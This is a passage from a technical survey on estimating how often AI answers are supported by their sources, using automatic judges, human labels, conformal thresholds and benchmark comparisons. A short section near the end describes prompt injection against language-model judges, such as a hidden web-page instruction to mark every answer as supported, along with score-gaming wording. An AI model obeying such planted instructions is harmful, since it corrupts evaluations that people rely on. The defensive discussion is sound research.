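T5 was most lenient with WebGPT. It accepted more of WebGPT's sentences than of GPT-3.5's, both supported and unsupported. This may be because WebGPT copies the wording of its passages closely. Training a system to copy more from its passages could therefore raise the measured support rate even if the true rate didn't change.

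*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes fitting the true rate by maximum likelihood while keeping the judge's error rates within set bounds. This method can rule out impossible estimates like 116%, but it can't determine the judge's error rates on a system whose answers nobody has labelled.

Correcting two systems with the same error rates can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to judge two smaller models' answers to exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The shared correction made the error much worse because the judge's J was 0.09 for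 Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

Using separate error rates for each model removed most of that bias, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with its uncertainty, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between systems. But a shared correction can mislead even when J is similar for both systems. In mathematics, the two values of J were compatible and Gemma was truly ahead by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put it 9 points behind.

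*Verify with Caution* reports that the correction brought no improvement when the judge's error rates were estimated on answers from a system that made few errors. An estimate of specificity from SALAD's WebGPT answers, for example, would be based on only 33 unsupported sentences.

### Combining human labels with automatic verdicts

Measuring a judge's error rates requires human labels, which also give a direct estimate of the support rate, but there are usually few of them. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example in which a system's true accuracy is 73.3%. A slightly biased automatic rater grades 5,000 examples, giving an estimate of about 70%. Sampling error on that many examples is only about 1.3 points, so the interval around the estimate is narrow but excludes the true value. An estimate from 100 human labels is unbiased but uncertain by almost nine points either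 way.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method for combining human labels with a judge's verdicts. It takes the judge's average on a large unlabelled set and adds the human average minus the judge's average on a small labelled set. Suppose the judge accepts 43% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. People label another 200, chosen at random, and find 85% supported, while the judge accepts 45% of the same 200. The estimate is 43 + (85 − 45) = 83%. The human labels remove the judge's bias, and comparing the judge's acceptance rates on the two sets shows whether the 200 were typical.

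A later version adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human rate on labelled answers + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. For the chat judge, the estimate is least uncertain when λ is about 0.17, which gives 85 + 0.17 × (43 − 45) = 84.7%.

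*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of each method and proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula when the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. The table shows the approximate half-width of a 95% interval, in percentage points, calculated with the paper's formulas for a true rate of 85%, 200 human labels and 2,000 unlabelled answers.

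| Method | With the chat judge | With the SALAD judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.9 | ±4.9 |
| Correction formula | ±19.3 | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±7.7 | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±4.8 | ±4.3 |

With either judge, the correction formula and the untuned method do worse than averaging the 200 labels alone. Only the tuned method helps, and it helps very little with the chat judge. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about R², the squared correlation between verdicts and labels. The reduction is about 7% for the chat judge and 26% for the SALAD judge, so a small entailment model can reduce the amount of annotation needed but can't replace it.

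Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be before the correction formula beats estimating the rate directly from the same labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 91% when the true rate is 85%. On a benchmark of user preferences between chatbots, none of the seven language-model judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

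The correction formula does have one advantage, which is that it still works when labels from one system are reused for another with a different true rate, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. Suppose a developer labels answers from a system with a true rate of 85% and reuses the labels for a system with a true rate of 60%. If its error rates don't change, the chat judge will accept 34% of the second system's answers. Prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 adds the 42-point difference between the first system's true rate and its acceptance rate, which gives 76%, while the correction formula returns 60%. Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations that only the correction formula stays unbiased under this kind of shift. It therefore suits repeated measurements of a system whose quality changes but whose style doesn't. Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels from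 each system, and even with them it can be inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, estimating it at 15 points.

*ARES* (2023) applies prediction-powered inference to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It uses language-model judges to grade each component of a system and a human-labelled validation set to correct the judges' average error. It then calculates a 95% interval for each system and ranks the systems by the midpoints. Two systems with overlapping intervals may be in the wrong order. The correction can also favor some systems over others if the labelled answers don't represent every system in the ranking.

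A judge's errors can depend on more than which system wrote the answer. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that treats automatic verdicts as noisy observations alongside human labels. It allows the judge's errors to differ according to whether retrieval succeeded, whether the system declined to answer and whether the answer was correct. Their preliminary data didn't support assuming that errors about retrieval and errors about answers were independent. This flexibility adds 18 parameters, which require more labels to estimate.

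### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use human labels to choose a threshold that comes with a guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a version that deletes doubtful claims from an answer:

1. Split each answer into claims and give every claim a score.
2. For each answer in a labelled calibration set, find the lowest threshold that removes all its unsupported claims.
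3. Sort these thresholds. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, take the 90th lowest.
4. Delete every claim in a new answer that scores below it.

At least 90% of new answers should then contain no unsupported claims, provided that they come from the same source as the calibration answers and that the labels are right. The 90% refers to whole answers, not to the share of claims supported in each one. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that much of an answer remains, since an answer with every claim deleted contains no unsupported ones.

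The scores can come from an entailment model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests several ways of calculating them, including a strict one that accepts a claim only if at least one sentence of the source supports it and none contradicts it. With a long source, one sentence wrongly judged to contradict a good claim would be enough to reject it.

Jenkins and Cardei show that such a guarantee depends little on the judge's quality. Their method returns one set of passages that should include at least one supporting the claim, and another that should include at least one refuting it. One VitaminC claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on 10 February 2020. One version of the evidence gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627, and the method correctly puts the first in the supporting set and the second in the refuting set.

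With a target of 90%, the support set included a supporting passage for 92.1% of the VitaminC claims that had one. When Jenkins and Cardei replaced the DeBERTa model with a weaker RoBERTa trained on MNLI, that share fell only to 87.7%, but the average set grew from 3.3 passages to 6.7. On claims that were nearly all supported, the share of correct verdicts fell from 89.8% to 51.6%. Calibration made up for the weaker model by returning more passages, which helps a person looking for evidence but does not make the verdicts more accurate.

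The guarantee also weakens when the data change. A threshold calibrated on FEVER reached only 77.9% on VitaminC. Even within FEVER, it reached only 83.3%, apparently because claims about different Wikipedia pages vary too much for one part of the dataset to represent another.

Jenkins and Cardei then tried the VitaminC thresholds on a working system. A language model answered 60 questions from retrieved passages, and its answers contained 194 claims. For 176 of these, the retriever had found no supporting passage, often because the claim was only a remark that the passages lacked the information. The method still labelled 54.5% of those 176 claims as supported.

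## When is a larger model the better judge?

On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have checked against documents, the best systems of November 2026 score about ten points higher than the ALBERT judge. The gain comes partly from size and partly from training data better suited to the task. On a few kinds of text, small judges do about as well as language models that cost far more to run.

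### An entailment model with 11 billion parameters

The most direct way to improve the judge is to train a much larger entailment model. For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues trained T5-11B on ANLI and gave it the whole source text as the premise, up to 2,048 tokens. They compared it with SummaC's simple maximum, which used an entailment model trained on VitaminC, presumably the usual ALBERT-xlarge. The table gives AUROC in percent. The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's model was trained on examples from both.

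| Test set | T5-11B | SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence BBC summaries (MNBM) | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| One-sentence BBC summaries (QAGS) | 83.8 | 78.1 |
| Longer news summaries (SummEval) | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| Dialogue (Q2) | 72.7 | 77.4 |
| Dialogue (DialFact) | 77.7 | 84.1 |
| Sentences with swapped words (PAWS) | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| Average of nine datasets | 81.5 | 81.4 |

T5 is larger than SummaC but averaged only 0.1 points more. It did better on the BBC summaries, which condense an article into one sentence, so no single article sentence is likely to support them. SummaC did better on dialogue, where the evidence is about 25 words long and comes from Wikipedia, much like VitaminC's.

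The PAWS result also suggests that the ALBERT judge detects many word swaps, since counting shared words gives an AUROC of only 51.1% on that dataset. PAWS pairs are single sentences, though, and a swap inside a long passage may be harder to detect.

Larger models did better when the training data stayed the same. A T5 with about 770 million parameters, also trained on ANLI, averaged 76.8%, 4.7 points below T5-11B. Combining judges helped about as much. Averaging the scores of T5-11B and SummaC gave 83.8%, and adding a method that generates and answers questions raised this to 86.0%.

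Google later published a T5-11B trained on MNLI, VitaminC and four other datasets instead of ANLI, and researchers adopted it to grade citations. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for answers with citations, checks whether all the passages a sentence cites, joined together, entail it. It also marks a citation as irrelevant if the passage alone doesn't support the sentence and the other cited passages do. On SALAD, what appears to be the same T5 model averaged only 2.4 points more than ALBERT. The T5 weights are about 22 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, roughly a hundred times the size of ALBERT's file.

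### Small models with better training data

Zha, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks*, kept the model small but trained it on a wider range of tasks. They trained a RoBERTa with 355 million parameters on 5.9 million examples from 28 datasets, including MNLI and VitaminC. They recast each task as deciding whether one text supports everything in another. In a reading-comprehension dataset, for example, the passage became the premise, and the question followed by a candidate answer became the hypothesis. A judge trained this way can take a short answer with its question, so the grader may not need a separate model to turn the two into a statement.

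Some of ALIGN's false examples come from hiding a quarter of a text's tokens and having a small language model fill the gaps. If a passage is too long for the model, ALIGN cuts it into chunks as long as the model can take alongside one answer sentence. It keeps the score from the best chunk for each sentence and averages those scores.

ALIGN scored 91.8% on VitaminC, compared with 73.9% for FLAN-T5, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters. That comparison favors ALIGN because it had trained on VitaminC. ALBERT had already scored about as high as ALIGN on VitaminC and only about a point lower on MNLI. ALIGN therefore improved little over ALBERT on the data they share, so any large advantage should appear on other kinds of text.

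*MiniCheck* used far less training data, designed specifically for checking generated text. Its first method starts from a claim:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences in its own words, which supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each leaving out one of the sentences. If a fact no longer follows, the claim is unsupported.

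As in VitaminC, the same claim appears with evidence that supports it and with similar evidence that doesn't. But here the support is spread over several sentences, and the evidence that fails to support the claim lacks information instead of contradicting it. VitaminC has no training examples with support spread over several sentences, and few where the evidence only lacks information.

The second method starts from real documents, so that the model also trains on natural text. GPT-4 summarizes part of a document in one sentence, then the researchers delete sentences from that part one at a time to see which facts in the summary lose their support. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. With 21,000 more from ANLI, the training set has 35,000 examples, compared with about 489,000 pairs in VitaminC alone.

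The model has to learn to detect a single unsupported fact in a sentence that is otherwise supported. For example, one generated sentence says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts the weather excuse and rejects only the labor one. Three of the sentence's four facts are supported, so a judge that relies on general resemblance to the interview would probably accept it.

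The paper's best model, a FLAN-T5 with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at the time without splitting the claims first, and it cost about one four-hundredth as much.

Vectara's HHEM is another small model built for this task. Tamber and colleagues at Vectara report that the company has used it since 2023 for its public ranking of language models by hallucination rate. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% in October 2026. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, and Gemini 4 Argon had a higher rate than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro (12.1% against 7.0%).

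Newer models may add more unsupported claims to their summaries, or HHEM's error rates may differ between systems, for instance if newer models paraphrase more and HHEM rejects more paraphrases. The ranking alone can't show which explanation is right. Tamber and colleagues say they built FaithJudge because existing detectors are limited. It prompts a language model with examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

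### Prompted language models

A general-purpose language model can do the same job if it is given the passage and the answer and asked whether the passage supports the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that researchers mostly use such models with few or no examples and no further training.

An early comparison strongly favored this approach. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions*, Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi (2023) asked chatbots about health claims, such as whether vegetarians are unaffected by COVID. They tested several judges on whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or did neither, using 463 responses whose labels all the annotators had agreed on. The table gives their F1 scores.

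| Judge | Agrees | Disagrees | Neutral | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models trained on MNLI | 0.59–0.68 | 0.47–0.66 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.51–0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Neutral responses were the hardest for the MNLI models. The gap is also wide in the "agrees" column, which matters more to a grader who merges neutral with contradiction. These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the study doesn't describe any of the entailment models as trained on VitaminC. The responses were also much longer than MNLI's premises, so the gap may partly reflect length.

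LLM-AggreFact gives a more current comparison. It began with the ten datasets in *MiniCheck*, and *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* added an eleventh, RAGTruth. In Hobbs and Hinson's list of its standings as of 15 November 2026, the top five are all "decision models". Like entailment models, these return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, but three of them have 27 billion parameters, about 450 times as many as ALBERT.

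The table compares the first of these, nimble-v4-max, with the ALBERT judge and with GPT-4o, whose leaderboard scores appear in *HalluGuard* (2025). The figures are balanced accuracy in percent. The last row averages scores on only the original ten datasets because ALBERT has no score for RAGTruth.

| Text | ALBERT-xlarge | GPT-4o (May 2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matched with evidence afterwards (REVEAL) | 85.3 | 86.5 | 89.0 |
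| Long answers (LFQA) | 77.6 | 83.6 | 89.0 |
| Summaries of council meetings | 71.0 | 79.8 | 82.4 |
| Answers from search engines (ClaimVerify) | 69.7 | 69.0 | 75.9 |
| Answers to questions written by experts (ExpertQA) | 55.2 | 59.6 | 60.4 |
| Older summaries of CNN news | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| Average of ten datasets | 67.9 | 75.1 | 78.4 |

These averages give a Youden's J of about 0.36 for ALBERT and 0.57 for nimble-v4-max. Even with the newer judge, the measured difference between two systems would therefore be over 40% smaller than the true difference, and the support rates would still need correcting.

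Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which their company sells, scored 79.51% across all eleven datasets, against 79.45% for nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore's 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so this is a tie. The system asks two decision models, and usually a general-purpose language model, about each part of a claim.

The full system scored 76.45% on CNN summaries, much better than the leading single models. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models caught only 21 on its own. For more than half of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, the correct judgment depended on checking one sentence at a time. Even a large model can miss one wrong detail in an otherwise correct summary, so splitting summaries into sentences remains useful.

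The closer check also made the system stricter. On WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences with citations, it accepted 71% of supported claims, while the decision model alone accepted 88%. A rule that compared numbers in the claim and the source rejected 107 supported claims across the benchmark and caught only 29 unsupported ones. This is another reason to treat a number check as a flag for review.

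### Equal accuracy with different errors

The leaderboard's average doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models of autumn 2026, with the decision model Jev on the same 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, 45 from each dataset. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's published counts.

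| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Cost per thousand claims | $0.05 | $8.93 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 27% |
| Measured support rate (true rate 60.0%) | 58.4% | 49.7% |

The half-point difference in accuracy is well within sampling error, but the difference in accepted unsupported claims is not. Astra is the better choice for a developer who wants to block unsupported answers. Someone measuring a support rate would have come closer with Jev, because on this mix of claims it wrongly accepted almost as many as it wrongly rejected.

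More reasoning made little difference. At a higher effort setting, Astra scored 74.1% and cost $10.70 per thousand claims. The prompt at both settings called for a verdict without written reasoning, so extra reasoning might have helped more with a different prompt.

Jev also returns a probability, as an entailment model does, while OpenAI's interface provides none for Astra, so a grader can adjust the threshold only for Jev. When Do Rosario and Atef kept only its most confident verdicts, 97.1% of the claims Jev accepted had support, but those verdicts covered only about a third of all claims.

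They then sent the claims Jev was less confident about to Astra. This combination scored 74.1% at $2.92 per thousand claims, about a third of Astra's price. But sending the same share of claims at random did just as well, so Jev's confidence did not help identify which verdicts needed checking. Both models were also wrong on 66 of the same claims, three times as many as if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tests a different grading task, similarly reports that the two kinds of judge make mistakes on the same cases.

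### Mistakes in the labels

Some of a judge's apparent errors are mistakes by the annotators. Honovich and colleagues found wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples from *TRUE*. Among 80 examples that the three best methods all got wrong, 35 had wrong labels.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labeling mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each example. If one of them disagreed with the human label, three language-model judges assessed its reasoning, and the researchers inspected the 344 cases that passed. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and another 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the judge had to know that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

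Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking. Scores here are F1 averaged over the two labels.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |

The small model's earlier advantage over o1 came from examples with doubtful labels. But the correction method probably favors language models somewhat, because the researchers inspected only labels that a language model had disputed. Any mistake that the models shared with the annotators therefore remained. The researchers excluded the four models used for this step from the ranking, but other language models may make similar mistakes.

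Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the 12 language models tested, and o1 with examples did best overall. MiniCheck fell furthest behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Training a small model on artificial examples of such claims narrowed that gap, so the gap isn't entirely due to model size.

The benchmark is probably noisier than the corrected sample suggests. Before looking for wrong labels, Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of the statements because a language model classified them as ambiguous or impossible to verify as written. One began with "This" without indicating what the word referred to. Such statements remain in LLM-AggreFact and may partly explain why even the best systems score below 80% on it. They also make a half-point lead nearly meaningless.

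### Where small judges keep up

Small judges do best on REVEAL, where the evidence is Wikipedia passages. ALBERT came within about four points of nimble-v4-max there, and a newer small model came even closer to the large ones. The table combines three pages from Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results: *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL* (2026), *Binary Fact-checking on MediaSum* (2026) and *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank* (2026). AlignScore-large is an earlier model by Zha's group with the same size and basic design as ALIGN. The scores are again F1 averaged over both labels.

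| Text | AlignScore-large | MiniCheck | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 92.2 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Interview summaries (MediaSum) | 75.8 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 80.2 |
| Meeting summaries (MeetingBank) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 83.8 | 87.6 |

On REVEAL, AlignScore-large matches o3 and is 1.5 points behind GPT-5, but on the meeting summaries it is 11 points behind GPT-5. Summaries of long conversations combine remarks from several places, so a model that compares one chunk with one sentence has difficulty judging them.

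CNN summaries seem to be an exception. Hobbs and Hinson report that FactCG, a small model built on DeBERTa, scores 70.1% on them, ahead of all the leading decision models (63.9% to 67.8%). But the set has only 57 unsupported summaries, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by almost a point. Changing three could remove FactCG's lead over the closest decision model.

A larger input limit doesn't make long documents easy to judge. ALBERT takes 512 tokens, while a current language model can read a whole report at once. But one of the decision models in GauntletScore averaged 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more. The two averages come from different datasets, so length may not be the only cause of the difference.

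### Cost, repeatability and hidden instructions

Checking a text claim by claim raises the total cost because each claim needs at least one verdict. In an example from *MiniCheck*, short biographies contain 26 to 41 facts each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 verdicts per biography. At the prices Do Rosario and Atef measured, that would cost between $1.16 and $1.83 with GPT-6 Astra and at most one cent with Jev.

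LLM-AggreFact's organizers estimated in 2024 that running their whole benchmark cost as much as $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware. ALBERT is even smaller, but it has to run many times to compare an answer with every sentence of a long document. The cost of checking a few hundred answers is negligible with any of these judges. Cost matters more when a judge has to check every answer a product gives, or score millions of answers while another model is being trained.

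A model with public weights gives more repeatable results. The same ALBERT file will give practically the same score for the same pair years later. A company can change or withdraw a hosted judge, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the support rate comes from the system or the judge. Hobbs and Hinson warn that, for this reason, nobody may be able to rerun their test exactly. Even without an announced change, Jev's accuracy moved by 0.8 points between two runs on the same claims, more than the gap between Jev and Astra.

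A hosted judge can also refuse to answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that Claude declined 10.7% of the examples in a safety dataset because of content filtering. A support rate calculated from the remaining examples would describe only part of the system's output.

Language-model judges may also follow instructions in the text they are supposed to grade. For example, a web page could contain a hidden instruction to mark every answer as supported. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, describe how attackers can manipulate language models that screen text for such instructions. They screen with an entailment model instead, because it can only return scores and can't carry out a command.

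An entailment model is immune to commands, but an attacker could still search for wording that raises its score. Datta and colleagues include an attack of this kind in their tests. Its immunity to commands matters most when the passages come from the open web and someone could profit from a favorable verdict.

### Who still uses the ALBERT judge?

As of 2026, the ALBERT judge and SummaC serve mainly as baselines. Hobbs and Hinson list SummaC among the earlier checkers, and Mujahid and colleagues included it in their 2025 stress test of scoring methods. Researchers also used both directly in 2024. Mahapatra and Garain ranked language models with SummaC's trained variant, and Zhang and colleagues built INFUSE on the ALBERT checkpoint. The scoring script in RL4LMs still supports ALBERT for training text generators, where a score that takes little compute is especially useful.

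Newer work with small entailment models, including the 2026 studies of clinical summaries and of conformal thresholds, tends to use DeBERTa. Large evaluations have begun to divide the grading between people and language models. NIST, the US standards institute, published such judgments for its 2025 TREC evaluation of search and question-answering systems. People judged whether some answer sentences were supported, and GPT-5 mini judged others.
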